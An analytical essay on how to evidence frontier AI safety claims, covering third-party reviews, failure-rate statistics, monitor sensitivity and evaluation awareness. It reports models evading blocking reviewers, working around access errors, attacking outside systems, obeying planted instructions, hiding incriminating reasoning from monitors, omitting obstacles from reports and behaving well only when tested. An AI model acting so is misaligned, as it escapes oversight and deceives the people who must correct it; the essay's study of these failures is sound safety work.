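METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. METR based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

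Those findings are compatible, because a conclusion can be probably true while the evidence offered for it is weak. I. J. Good's measure of evidence shows the difference. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80% confident that the risk is low, and the developer's methods have a 95% chance of reporting a low risk when it is low. If they would also report a low risk 70% of the time when it was high, a reassuring report raises the reviewer's confidence only to 84%. If they would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, the report would raise it to almost 99%. A developer therefore needs to show how often its methods catch a dangerous model, for example by testing them on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

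A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capability is also weaker for the developer's next model, which can usually do more. METR's agreement therefore provides much less support for releasing a successor than it did for the models under review, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

Reviewers also reach different conclusions depending on what they are allowed to see. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report does disclose some lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's section-by-section commentary, discusses one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

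METR has had access to unpublished material since the first of these reviews, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. For a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined Anthropic's unpublished evidence with its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from tests it had not released. A reviewer with its own tests can check the developer's claims as well as its reasoning.

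Review can also lead a developer to change its argument. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research. In the second, METR anticipated that Anthropic would change the public report.

OpenAI has started a similar arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside groups that will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangement's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR also took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so it now reviews both companies closely. If METR's methods miss a certain kind of problem, the evidence for both companies could have the same gap.

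### Arguing that a model cannot help

The simplest safety case for a frontier model is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A developer that cannot make this argument can instead argue that its safeguards control the model or that the model can be trusted not to cause harm, but both claims are harder to prove. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks for Astra, because it has judged the model capable of mounting them.

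In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to use Assurance 2.0 to attach a probability to an inability argument. They started from a published template by Goemans and colleagues. Its top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two subclaims: the model does not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

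Evaluators can test the first subclaim by setting the model hacking tasks and comparing its score with a human apprentice's, but they cannot test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template therefore proposes watching for new attacks after release. Barrett and colleagues give an invented example in which the developer takes the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. The argument in the example is that the damage would stay below $1 billion, because no past attack of a new type did that much harm in the first seven days after its detection.

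The table shows how they divided the seven days, with the confidence they assumed for illustration.

| Subclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% |
| Staff update the safety case within another five days | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 80% |

Multiplying these gives 43%. But each subclaim also depends on a side claim about its evidence, such as that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembles a real emergency. A fourth side claim is that the three steps follow each other without delay. Including doubts about all four side claims lowers confidence to about 20%. The more cautious calculation, which starts at 100% and subtracts every doubt, gives a negative number that they round up to zero.

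Each of this fragment's seven parts would need 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole. In a case with ten times as many parts, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3%, since one part is a forecast of whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. They had included a defeater on this point, that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure.

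Changing the procedure would help more here than gathering better evidence. The developer spends five of the seven days updating its safety case while the model is still available. If it suspended the model first and updated the case afterwards, it could respond in two days and would not need to be 90% sure of the paperwork. But a fast response does not limit the damage from an attack that goes unnoticed for months, so the developer still has to justify the 60%.

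Barrett and colleagues' attempt to handle that doubt became circular. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any remaining doubt. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot predict new attacks, but assessing the risk that monitoring will fail requires some idea of how harmful those attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack of any kind.

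### A panel of language models

To obtain the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, replacing the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies estimated the probabilities in rounds, stopping when the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points or after five rounds. Copies whose answers changed little between rounds counted for more in the final figure.

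That weighting is based on consistency rather than accuracy, which Cooke's method uses. A simulated expert that repeated the same wrong answer in every round would receive a high weight, and one that changed its answer after learning something from the others would receive a lower one.

The panel answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Good calibration is a fairly weak test, because if 35 of the 100 questions had ended in "yes", a panel that answered 35% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's answers were indeed less extreme than the human ones. The panel was also wrong more often when its members disagreed,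 though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the original template would turn out to be justified.

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data make the developer's evaluation misleading | 73% |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Victims do not disclose serious attacks | 69% |
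| Combined test scores hide real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| The developer cannot see how users enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes to defeat the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

If the eight doubts were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about one in 3,700. But the template was a sketch, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of them.

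Each estimate varied by only four to seven points across ten repeats of the whole procedure, which Barrett and colleagues present as a strength. But 50 copies of one model have the same training data and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement shows only that the procedure is repeatable. The 19% estimate for scheming deserves particular caution, because the model's training data ended in October 2023, before most of the research on that question. Barrett and colleagues think a mix of people and models would do better.

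Even with reliable inputs, the calculation would give a thorough case a worse score than one that leaves its assumptions unstated. Assurance 2.0 allows an assessor to correct the result by hand, but two assessors may then get different answers from the same case. The calculation also treats the subclaims as independent, although all three steps of the seven-day response may depend on the same team and budget.

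Barrett and colleagues found the process more useful than the number. They recommend starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be justified, would most damage the argument and are easiest to check, so that a bad case fails early. They also want outsiders whose job is to attack the case, since a developer's staff have a motive to find their own model safe. Finally, they suggest making a weaker, numerical claim, such as a limit on the probability of harm above a stated cost, which would supply the frequency that the frameworks leave out.

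### Forecasts from human experts

Experts have estimated some of these risks directly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted a set of safeguards.

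Such estimates are easier to turn into an acceptance criterion than words like "low". If the annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people rises by 1.2 percentage points, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. A developer could then ask how much of that increase its own model accounts for and whether its safeguards remove enough of it.

Most of the specialists did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests indicated that one already had by the time the study came out. This forecast works like one of Cooke's seed questions, and the panel got it badly wrong. The panel's risk estimates may still be right, since someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still understand how outbreaks start. But a developer that used the panel's timetable to decide when to strengthen its safeguards would have been years late.

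### What outside rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice. Under the code, a developer must define measurable levels of risk based mainly on capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin because tests may be weak and safeguards may work less well than expected. The developer reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office and usually has to involve independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

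The code lets the developer choose the levels and the size of the margin, but it treats at least 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. That is far longer than the few days OpenAI's testers described in 2025, but half as long as it took to find some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities.

Coverage of unreleased models is also partial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the EU rules and a similar Californian law, applies to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. The research model that broke into Hugging Face might fall within that exception, but a dangerous capability in a model that never escaped might not.

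In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI proposes common limits under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company does not specify the first threshold or the evidence that would pass the check.

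The United States relies on government access to models instead of published criteria. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which agencies could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

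*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. A developer can therefore fail the government's review without knowing the standard in advance. The government may have good reason to keep its tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. It could still publish what a model must show and how sure the examiners have to be, as NHTSA did for pedestrian braking.

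## What statistical and coverage evidence can show about a frontier model

A published standard could set a maximum failure rate per conversation, where a failure might mean giving usable instructions for making a poison gas. Developers can test against such a limit far more easily than carmakers can, because a model completes a conversation in seconds and thousands of copies can run at once. If a developer runs about 3 million representative conversations without a failure, which a large developer can afford to do, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million fails.

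But a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. At a billion conversations a day, a model with that failure rate would fail 1,000 times daily. Showing that a model fails at most once a day would take 3 billion conversations without a failure, or three days of its entire traffic, so in practice that evidence could come only after release.

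### Failures that nobody notices

Nobody can read 3 million conversations, so developers use other models to check them. If the checker catches only a fraction s of failures, each conversation has a probability of sp of producing a recorded failure. A run of n conversations without one then shows only that

p < 3 / (sn)

The table applies this to 3 million conversations with no recorded failure.

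| Share of failures caught | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

Rates from real monitoring need the same correction for missed cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million. If the monitor caught only a tenth of such cases, the upper limit on the true rate would be two in 100,000.

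A failure can stay hidden for months, and a count made in the meantime will record it as a success. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the company informed the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

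A developer can estimate s by planting known failures among the conversations. If the checker finds all of 60 planted failures, the rule of three shows that it catches at least 95% of similar failures. The estimate doesn't carry over to other kinds of failure, because a checker that reliably spots poison recipes might never flag a false police tip. For failures it never flags, s is zero, and no number of clean conversations can put an upper limit on how often they occur.

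Mistakes in the answer key cause a similar problem for tests with right and wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect model would lose marks on those questions, and a model that made the same mistakes as the key would gain them.

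Comparisons between two models can also go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using 54,218 tasks that the company's employees had given Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete it, with another model simulating the software tools. A monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol 73, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

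However, the monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious failures but only 40% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. A developer therefore needs to measure s separately for each model.

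### Users who search for failures

The formula also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. For ordinary use, a developer can sample past traffic and save effort by testing the risky part more heavily. If one conversation in 10,000 asks about dangerous chemicals, and only those can produce a poison recipe, then an overall limit of one failure in a million conversations allows one failure in every 100 conversations about dangerous chemicals. Showing that the model meets this limit takes 300 of those conversations without a failure, instead of 3 million sampled from all traffic.

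The saving lasts only while the share stays at one in 10,000, and people who want a poison recipe will ask more than once. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra that hid malicious instructions in material the model would read. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% would imply about 0.6% per attempt and 45% after 100 attempts. The actual success rate probably rises more slowly because some attacks are much better than others, but a figure for one attempt still understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

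Attackers also share prompts that work. If 10,000 people each try a shared prompt once and it succeeds half the time, they cause 5,000 failures, five times the daily total from a model that only just meets the one-in-a-million limit.

Even without an attacker, a small change in the wording of instructions can alter the failure rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A failure rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and the developer controls only some of the instructions a model receives.

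### New versions and long tasks

Frequent updates are less of an obstacle here than for driverless cars. After the Astra card of 3 September, OpenAI published safety documents for new or updated models on 7 October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*), 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*) and 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*). Strictly, the count restarts with each new or updated model, but at a billion conversations a day, a staged release to 0.1% of traffic produces 3 million in three days.

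Applying the old version's record to the new one is riskier. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card, in which OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and OpenAI had to adjust the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to attacks fell. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore needs a separate φ, the confidence that the new release is no worse, for each kind of failure.

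Developers can run fewer trials of long tasks because each one takes more time and computation. 500 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below 0.6%. With long tasks, it also matters more whether failures are counted per action or per task. A model that does something harmful in one action per million will do so in about 1% of tasks that take 10,000 actions each.

Runs may not be independent either, because agents can influence one another. In one of OpenAI's tests, a message board contained instructions to act improperly. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If a thousand copies of a model like Sol read the same message, their runs would be closer to one trial than to a thousand independent ones.

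The number of runs used to calculate a failure rate can also be too large, if it includes runs in which the failure could not have happened. Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 items, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger scan. All four cases came from evaluations by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system, so a rate of four in 481 million would be misleadingly low. If 1,000 runs had a live connection by mistake, the rate among those runs would be one in 250.

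### Harms too severe to count

Even a billion conversations a day do not provide enough evidence to show that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low. Suppose a regulator accepts a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a model contributes to a disaster. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit would take 3,000 years of service without a disaster. The conversations that lead to a disaster might also look harmless individually if an attacker spread the work over many accounts.

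Neither model in OpenAI's coding simulation received a level 4 flag, which the monitor gives when it classifies an action as part of a wider harmful plan. With 54,218 tasks and a perfect monitor, this puts the rate below about one in 18,000. The fall in milder level 3 flags does little to tighten that limit, even if a developer extrapolates from them as traffic researchers do from near misses, because the two levels probably have different causes. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. Training can reduce both without affecting whether a model would ever pursue a plan of its own.

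### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users. In Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), evaluators reported signs of recognition in about 13% of automated test transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. According to the November card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

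Fortune reported that Claude recognised tests especially often when the scenario was strange or unusual, and a test of whether a model will sabotage its developer is likely to look strange. The tests a model doesn't recognise may therefore leave out the situations that matter most, and a larger sample from the same source would leave them out too. If recognition were random, the developer could correct for it by counting only the unrecognised tests. If those were half the total, the upper limit on the failure rate would double.

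The table shows the effect on a reviewer's beliefs, using invented starting figures.

| Type of model | Before testing | After a very long clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 70% | 93% |
| Misbehaves, including in tests | 25% | 0% |
| Behaves well only in tests | 5% | 7% |

Testing rules out the second type and makes the third slightly more likely. Running a thousand times as many tests would not change the last column, because the first and third types pass every test.

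Counting how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. OpenAI warns that reasoning about graders and oversight, which it calls metagaming, may not remain readable as training continues. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. This assumption goes beyond the measurements, but a cautious reviewer could reasonably plan for it.

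A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it attacks a target only because it believes the target is simulated. UK AISI could not tell how far this explained Astra's attacks. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The belief that it was in a simulation therefore explained its actions at most partly.

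OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by replaying past conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. This reduces the chance that a model recognises the test, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). In the coding replay, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognition in 9.6% of tasks, far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This gives some reassurance about recognition that the models put into words, but none about recognition they leave unstated.

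### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method needs far fewer queries than the rule of three because it measures how close each query comes to producing a failure. A model given the same query 10,000 times may refuse 9,999 times and answer once. They call this one-in-10,000 chance the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

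The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so the line can be extended to larger numbers. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by a fixed factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

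| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Asking each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly reveal no failures, but someone who sent a million different queries would find one that causes a failure one time in fifteen.

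Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers.

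The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler curve, fitted to all the queries instead of the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. A smaller and more realistic experiment, which repeatedly sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword, had an average error of only a factor of about 1.5.

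One study forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

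A 50-fold error is tolerable in a warning, but not in a sign-off against a fixed limit unless the developer leaves a very wide margin. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a day of a billion conversations means multiplying by a million. Jones and colleagues expect larger forecasts to work but did not test them, since checking one would take millions or billions of queries.

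The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. Like extrapolation from near misses in traffic, it can fail if the worst cases have a different cause from the milder ones. For example, if a secret phrase switched off a model's refusals, the scores of queries without that phrase would not reveal the problem. A developer could reduce the mismatch between test and later queries by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations, which would combine the method with OpenAI's deployment simulation.

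### Right once and right every time

Reliability on ordinary tasks is much easier to measure than the risk of disaster, but the result depends on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The table gives results for four of the models.

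| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind when all 16 answers must be right. About four of those points come from refusals to answer. The first column is a fair guide for someone who will check the answer, but a company that wants to run thousands of similar jobs without checking them should use the last column.

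If all 16 answers were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the last column would be about 70% and Claude Opus 5.5's about 23%. The actual scores are much higher because a model tends to get the same question right every time or wrong every time. Repeating a question therefore adds little evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 3,264 answers, but its confidence interval is about as wide as it would be with 370 independent answers.

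Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so these percentages do not estimate failure rates in everyday use. A model also graded the answers, and a second model that audited those marked wrong judged that about 3% might be acceptable. This audit measures false alarms, but s depends on how many wrong answers the grader marked right.

### What a catalogue of situations would contain

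Families of similar questions are a small version of the scenario types used in driving, and results on them suggest that passing one test is weak evidence of passing similar ones. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one version only weakly predicted failure on the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 80.5% in the last column is barely above the 77.4% expected if results on the four versions were independent. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on just one version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together had 11. A tester who had tried only one of those three would probably have marked the whole type as safe.

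A catalogue for a general-purpose model would also need far more types, because it would have to describe what the user wants, the language, the tools and permissions, the length of the task, and what else the model reads during the task. Six such features with ten values each give a million combinations but only 1,500 pairs, so a developer could test every pair and find obvious gaps, such as having no long tasks in Swahili. Given Kelly and colleagues' results, one success per pair would be weak evidence of how the model handles that pair in general.

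Existing lists mostly describe skills or kinds of failure instead of situations. Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes shared on social media and sorted 500 trial questions into 23 skills, 20 of which remained after quality checks. OpenAI's monitor for the coding simulation tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from 6 in earlier work. The company expanded the list to make it more comprehensive, so the increase doesn't measure how quickly new kinds of failure are appearing.

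A developer could use the Good–Turing method to estimate how likely the next conversation is to show a new kind of failure. If the developer replayed 100,000 conversations and found 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, that probability would be about 12 in 100,000. The estimate would apply only to similar traffic and to failures that the monitor can recognise.

Some evidence suggests that the discovery of failures does not slow down. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the worst query generally became more dangerous as the number of queries grew. New types of test also keep exposing failures in models that did well on related tests, as Astra's results show.

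| Test of whether the model respects a limit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks a planted system outside its assigned cybersecurity task | 55% | 0% |
| Works around an access error or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks outside targets when internet access seems to be on by accident (UK AISI) | Not reported | 12% |

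Someone who had stopped after the first two rows would have seen a perfect record. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in such tests does not establish that Astra will respect every limit. OpenAI wrote the second test after its models broke into Hugging Face, and UK AISI based the last one on recent attacks by models on real software projects. Because these tests were prompted by incidents, the catalogue was incomplete beforehand and probably still is.

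Automated attackers can generate new attacks until none work, but this may not solve the problem, because the attacking model, like a scenario generator, may only have run out of variations. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts in its fixed attack tests from an attacker that it did not use in training. Developers could extend the idea by having outside groups build attackers separately and counting the successful attacks that each one finds and the others miss.

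### Which methods carry over

| Method | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the stopping rule in advance | Whole | The mathematics is the same for any repeated trial, and trials are cheap |
| Counting conversations without failure | To narrow claims | It needs a defined failure, a stable source of conversations and a checker with a known s |
| Adding evidence from earlier models | To narrow claims | A new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another |
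| Testing risky requests more often | To narrow claims | Attackers can change how common those requests are |
| Replaying past conversations | To narrow claims | It suits ordinary use of existing tools, which may differ from future use |
| Extreme-value forecasts | As a warning | Errors are large, and a failure with a separate cause gives no sign in advance |
| Covering a catalogue of situations | Not as a reason to stop | No complete list exists, and one success says little about similar cases |
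| Any count of clean tests, for a model that may behave well only in tests | Fails | Good and deceptive models produce the same results |

A narrow claim can still be useful. OpenAI could use the 34 flags in 54,218 tasks to state with 95% confidence that Astra takes a level 3 action in at most one in 1,200 coding tasks like those OpenAI employees had set. If the monitor catches only half of such actions, the limit is one in 600. A company deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on its own code could weigh that figure against the damage a deleted database would cause, if the company's tasks and permissions resemble OpenAI's.
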